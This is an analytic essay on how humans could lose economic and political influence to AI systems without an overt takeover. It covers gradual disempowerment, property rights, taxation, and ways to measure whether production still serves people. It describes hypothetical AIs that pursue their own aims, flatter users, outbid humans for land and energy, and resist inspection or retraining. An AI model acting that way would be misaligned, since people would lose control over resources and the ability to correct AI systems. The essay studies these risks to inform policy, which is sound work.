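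Someone would still have to carry out the punishment. Alexander suggests that advanced automated companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth. If the same courts also protected human property, humans could live under them as the Amish live under American law. An AI that let others seize human land might worry that its own would be next. But the history of the Americas is a reason not to rely on this. Settlers there had secure property rights against each other while taking land from people whose claims their courts refused to treat as equal.

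The proposal also conflicts with one of Korinek's conditions for human survival. In his model, humans are safe if AIs have no property rights, because humans then receive all the income from land and machines. AIs that could own property would have less reason to fight, but they could buy up land until people couldn't afford food. Korinek suggests a "human reservation", in which humans hold resources under restricted property rights. A law could combine the two ideas by letting AIs keep their earnings and enforce their contracts while barring them from buying the farmland, water and energy that people need to live.

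## Telling real integration from integration on paper

Humans could keep their shares and bank accounts, go on buying from AIs, and still have little influence over what the economy produces. Gray worried that an AI-only economy might stay linked to the human one only on paper. Contracts and dividends would still connect the two, so the links would look sound in company accounts and trade statistics. The test is whether production still changes when humans want something different.

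### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Their economic argument has five steps:

1. People steer the economy partly on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy. They steer it much more without trying, because firms need workers and customers.
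2. Most customers have money because they work. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because someone wants her work.
3. If AIs do the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers. In Restrepo's model, for example, labour's share of output tends to zero. Without a great deal of redistribution, people then make up a shrinking part of demand.
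4. Competition also pushes firms to let AIs decide whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use.
5. What firms produce therefore depends less and less on what people want.

Other pressures could speed this up. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AIs. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over. A student who thinks AI will do most accountancy in ten years has little reason to spend five years learning it. Firms will then have fewer human accountants to choose from, even if the AI turns out worse than students expected.

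Kulveit and colleagues think governments have served their citizens for similar reasons. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, so they had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even some autocracies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens much less. The companies could also use some of their profits to lobby against rules that protected human jobs, so people's economic and political losses could reinforce each other.

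In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while nearly all economic activity goes into AIs' own operations. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy or firms stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use.

No society has ever run without human labour, so nobody can test the argument directly. Its weakest point is probably the assumption that institutions will stop serving people they no longer need. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that essentially every developed country makes large payments to people whose work isn't considered very valuable, especially the elderly. But those countries still depend on other citizens' work, and most workers expect to grow old. Institutions would face a harder test if nobody's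 work were worth much.

### Whether owners would keep their income

People can have a claim on output without working for it. This is the main part of researcher Tom Davidson's reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AIs earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, because companies can build more computers quickly. If AIs still earn more than that, governments can tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

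Davidson also doubts that competition would shift ownership to AIs. An owner who wanted to keep up with rivals could tell her AIs to make as much money as possible and then never check on them. Removing human oversight might make a firm faster, but it wouldn't by itself give the AIs a right to the profits.

He accepts that the result could be extremely unequal, and there are good reasons to expect this. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution and above 0.9 for ownership of public shares. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. "Humans keep the capital" could therefore describe a world where most humans have almost none.

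Davidson thinks it is much harder to explain how everyone, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, could lose power. He guesses that, if AIs do what people intend, this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Critics answer that his reply depends heavily on the state. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but a person who lived entirely on dividends or public payments would have no income if courts stopped enforcing her claim to them. Jan Kulveit writes in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a corporation.

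Officials can also collect money in someone's name without giving that person any say over it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. But British kings lost their powers through force and the threat of it, rather than through gradual administrative change. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, its allies drove out James II, and later kings knew what had happened to those who resisted. If AIs gained control in a similar way, it would look more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual one.

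Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines hundreds of companies competing to sell AIs. People gradually come to accept AIs spending some resources on their own aims. They prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Those who object use less AI, so they fall behind and lose influence. Humans own a smaller share of the economy each year, although nobody has taken anything from them.

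### Whether ownership would survive rapid growth

Humans would begin the transition owning nearly everything, but a strong starting position may not secure them a share of the new wealth. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says the English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening when the Industrial Revolution began, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

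Something similar could happen to human shareholders. Factories replaced farmland as the most profitable thing to own, and AI may create kinds of property that don't exist yet. Many of the most successful new companies may need little outside investment, so owning shares in every existing company wouldn't give someone a share of every new one. Shareholders also know less about a company than its managers do, and that gap could become very wide if the managers were AIs. If those AIs could own property, they could keep some of the gains that shareholders failed to notice.

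One objection is that many of these problems would hold AIs back too. A law that keeps small investors out of private companies, for example, probably keeps most AIs out as well. The main winners would then be the humans with access to the best investments.

Even so, small losses can add up. Suppose humans own everything at first, but AIs keep 10% of the new wealth that human property generates and all of the new wealth that their own property generates. Each time total wealth doubles, the human share falls to 95% of what it was. After 20 doublings, humans own only 36% of all wealth, although they are about 376,000 times as rich as when they started. If AIs keep 1% instead of 10%, humans still own about 90%.

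Humans can miss out on some of the growth, but they need to keep those losses small or recover part of them. If governments took 5% of AIs' wealth at each doubling and gave it to people, the human share in the 10% case would settle at about 51% rather than fall towards zero.

Shareholders who spend their income may also end up owning a shrinking part of the economy. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that firms that pay profits to households would probably lose out to firms that have no effective owners or belong to other firms. Suppose two firms start at the same size and each earns 20% a year on its capital. One pays half its profit to human shareholders and grows by 10% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the firm that pays its shareholders has 15% of the two firms' combined capital. The shareholders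 could keep up by reinvesting everything, but then they would have no profits to live on.

Governments that tax AIs face the same choice, because whatever they take now can't grow and provide more revenue later. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares it to deciding how much to harvest. In a simple version of the paper's model, the best annual tax on AI-controlled capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. If AIs controlled $1,000 of capital, people would receive $40 that year and leave the rest to grow. This assumes that human governments could still collect the tax.

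### Why property rights might last

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that humans could keep their property even if their work became worthless. He sees secure property as a solution to a coordination problem. Owners invest and trade because they expect others to respect what they own, and an attack on one group's property makes everyone else's less secure.

Assadi's example is Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war against Alaska. Affection for Alaskans is part of the reason they don't, but he thinks the main reason is that seizing everything in one state would ruin trust in property rights across the country. If AIs had property of their own, they would have a similar reason to leave humans' property alone.

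Assadi thinks the protection could fail in at least three situations. A single AI might become so powerful that it needed no other traders. AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Or they might agree that only AIs can own things, and trust one another not to exclude anyone else. Assadi thinks such an agreement is less likely if AIs already have rights and work alongside humans in many different organisations, because "humans against AIs" would then be a less obvious division. His argument therefore depends on AI developing fairly gradually. He personally estimates a 5% to 10% chance that software improvements alone will cause a sudden explosion in AI ability.

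The argument also applies less well to taxes on property than to theft. AIs with enough political influence could support a land tax that applied equally to every owner but that most humans couldn't afford. No AI would have to worry that its own property was next, because it would already be paying the same tax.

### Whether a peaceful decline would be bad

Some people think humans could lose most of their relative power without great harm. They also cite the aristocracy. Industrialisation reduced aristocrats' influence, but it made most other people better off, and individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live any worse. Humans could likewise grow richer while AIs came to own most of the world. If AIs have interests that matter morally, their gains would count as well.

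Duvenaud thinks the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Their grandchildren could still join the new economy by becoming engineers or marrying into a factory owner's family. Humans with nothing to sell to AIs would have no such route, and their comfort would depend on property and law.

Duvenaud expects life to be good for a long time at first, because almost everything becomes cheaper. He worries about what happens after many more doublings of the economy, when land or power becomes scarce. A family might live happily on an acre that could support millions of AI minds, and others might come to see that as a selfish waste. He admits he has no conclusive argument against humans keeping a small income forever.

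The disagreement is partly about values, because someone who cares equally about humans and AIs will mind less if AIs get most of the resources. Duvenaud argues that humans should keep control and then decide what kind of future they want. They could still choose to give AIs a large part of it, whereas a loss of control might be impossible to undo.

### When an AI's trade counts as its owner's

Suppose a woman's AI agent buys a garden design from a man's agent for $50. The trading link is AI-AI, but if she asked for a garden design and he can spend the $50, the trade is a human-human trade by proxy and serves both people much as a direct trade would.

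That remains true only while the owners can direct their agents and collect what the agents earn. Directing an agent means being able to change its aims or stop it, and knowing enough about its work to tell when to do so. Collecting means being able to take the money out and spend it. An owner who can collect but not direct has an income but no influence over how the agent earns it. If she can't collect either, she owns the agent only on paper. Duvenaud fears that humans could become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they didn't understand.

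Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI's profits by how much control they give people over the capital. A basic income gives people money, but they can influence AI firms only by voting in elections. A sovereign wealth fund, through which a government owns shares, also gives the government a shareholder's influence and lets it collect dividends from firms that move abroad. If people receive their own shares, they can vote those shares directly.

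The most extreme option Trammell and Ho describe is to give each person a device that could direct, shut down or destroy some piece of valuable equipment. People could then switch off capital much as striking workers withdraw their labour. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this could be immensely dangerous, and use it mainly to illustrate how direct people's control of capital could be.

American proposals in 2026 are much more modest. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a bill that would use a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology firms pay into a separate fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. A one-time tax would give the public a stake in today's companies, but if most growth came from companies founded later, the fund would have to keep buying into them.

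### Measuring whom production serves

Suppose output grows tenfold while prices and the human population stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human consumption | 70 | 140 |
| Everything else | 30 | 860 |
| Human consumption as a share of output | 70% | 14% |

People are twice as rich, but they now use only about a seventh of what the economy makes, down from most of it. A 20% tax on human consumption would have raised 14% of output before the change and would raise only 2.8% after it. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become inadequate for this reason if AIs absorb a growing share of resources.

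Whether people have lost influence depends on what the other 860 is for. It could be factories and laboratories that will make things for people later, or computers that AIs build for their own purposes. One way to tell is to measure the human share of final demand:

human purchases for their own use ÷ all purchases for the buyer's own use

If the 860 will eventually serve people, it is investment, and humans still account for all final demand. If AIs use it for their own ends, the human share is 14%. The spending is hard to classify because a data centre looks the same in company accounts whichever purpose it serves. Kulveit argues that when AIs spend resources on goals of their own, economists should probably count this as consumption.

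The best available data are for human consumption as a share of output. Kulveit and colleagues report that American consumer spending has stayed fairly stable at around 70% of GDP. That figure leaves out public services such as schools, so it understates how much production goes to people. It also doesn't separate purchases people chose themselves from those an agent chose for them.

A second approach is to follow the money and ask how much of what AIs earn reaches humans as dividends, interest or public payments. If AIs or other non-human owners are entitled to a fraction ζ of the earnings, and governments tax all AI earnings at a rate t and pass the revenue on, the most that humans can receive is

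1 − ζ × (1 − t)

If ζ is 80%, a 50% tax raises the share of AI earnings that people can receive from 20% to as much as 60%. The formula adapts an equation that Growiec and colleagues use for a country where foreigners own some of the AI. They observe that it makes no difference to the country's residents whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AIs.

National accounts already distinguish what a country produces (gross domestic product) from what its residents earn (gross national income). Statisticians could apply the same method to humans and AIs, but they would need to know who ultimately benefits from every company, fund and digital wallet. The size of payouts alone can be misleading, because a growing company that pays out nothing may be reinvesting everything and still belong entirely to people, while a large payout may all go to a few families.

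The most direct measure is how far AI production responds when human spending changes:

percentage change in AI production ÷ percentage change in human spending

The table compares the two possible uses of the 860, assuming that AIs produce everything and people live entirely on what AI firms and governments pay them.

| | The 860 will serve people later | AIs use the 860 for themselves |
|---|---|---|
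| Human consumption as a share of output | 14% | 14% |
| Human share of final demand | 100% | 14% |
| Share of AI earnings paid out to humans now | 14% | 14% |
| Fall in AI production if people permanently spend 10% less | About 10% | 1.4% at most |

If firms invest to sell to people later, they will cut their plans when people spend less, and the response will be close to 1. If AIs use most output themselves, the response can't be above 0.14.

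This response would be hard to measure. A recession could reduce human spending and AI production at the same time without one causing the other, so researchers would need a change in spending with an outside cause, such as a tax rebate in one region. AI firms might also find other uses for their computers when people stopped buying, and total production would then hardly fall even though the firms had been serving people. Checking what the firms produce, as well as how much, would therefore help. If people start spending less on games and more on home repairs, firms that serve them should shift resources the same way.

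Existing statistics don't measure how much of AI's work is for people. Gondauri and Batiashvili gather figures on AI investment, firms' use of AI, robots, data centres' energy use and changes in the labour market, but these only show how quickly AI is spreading.

All three measures also take human wants as given. Kulveit compares people who deal with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old, whose parents can usually change what she wants. AIs could respond perfectly to human spending after shaping it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a related problem in how people actually use language models. It distinguishes simply deferring to an AI from deferring in a way that distorts a person's view of reality or leads her to judgements that don't reflect her values. Such research could help detect a problem that spending data would miss, but evidence about individual users can't establish how far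 it affects the whole economy.

### What Gray's two remedies would require

One of Gray's remedies is continuity of value, which would make a low human share of output less worrying. If AIs spent the 860 on medical research or other things people would endorse, humans could still get much of what they cared about, even if they bought only 14% of output.

For this to work, AIs would have to keep those aims while trading with each other, even if AIs with different aims grew faster. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for each AI to do what its designers intend, because competition between firms and governments with obedient AIs could still lead to a result none of them wanted. It also matters whom an AI obeys, since one that faithfully served a ministry might protect the ministry's interests over those of the minister or the public.

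Davidson is more optimistic, arguing that people with truthful AI advisers would see the danger coming and could use AI to help agree on a response. This requires people to keep choosing truthful advisers over flattering ones. They would also need a way to correct AIs whose aims had drifted, such as the legal power to inspect and retrain them, because customers who buy 14% of output can't achieve much by buying elsewhere.

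Gray's other remedy is to keep human-AI links robust, which requires humans either to have something AIs want to buy or to control something AIs need. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, proposes legal rights for AIs, but these wouldn't create demand for human work. In a discussion of the proposal, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether humans can keep an absolute or comparative advantage in making some goods.

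If humans had nothing to sell, the links would have to rest on ownership or law. Governments could require a human to approve large contracts, or reserve part of every AI company for human shareholders. The main countries would all have to enforce such rules, and a human's refusal would have to be able to stop a contract. If the company can find someone else to sign it the same afternoon, the link is only a formality.
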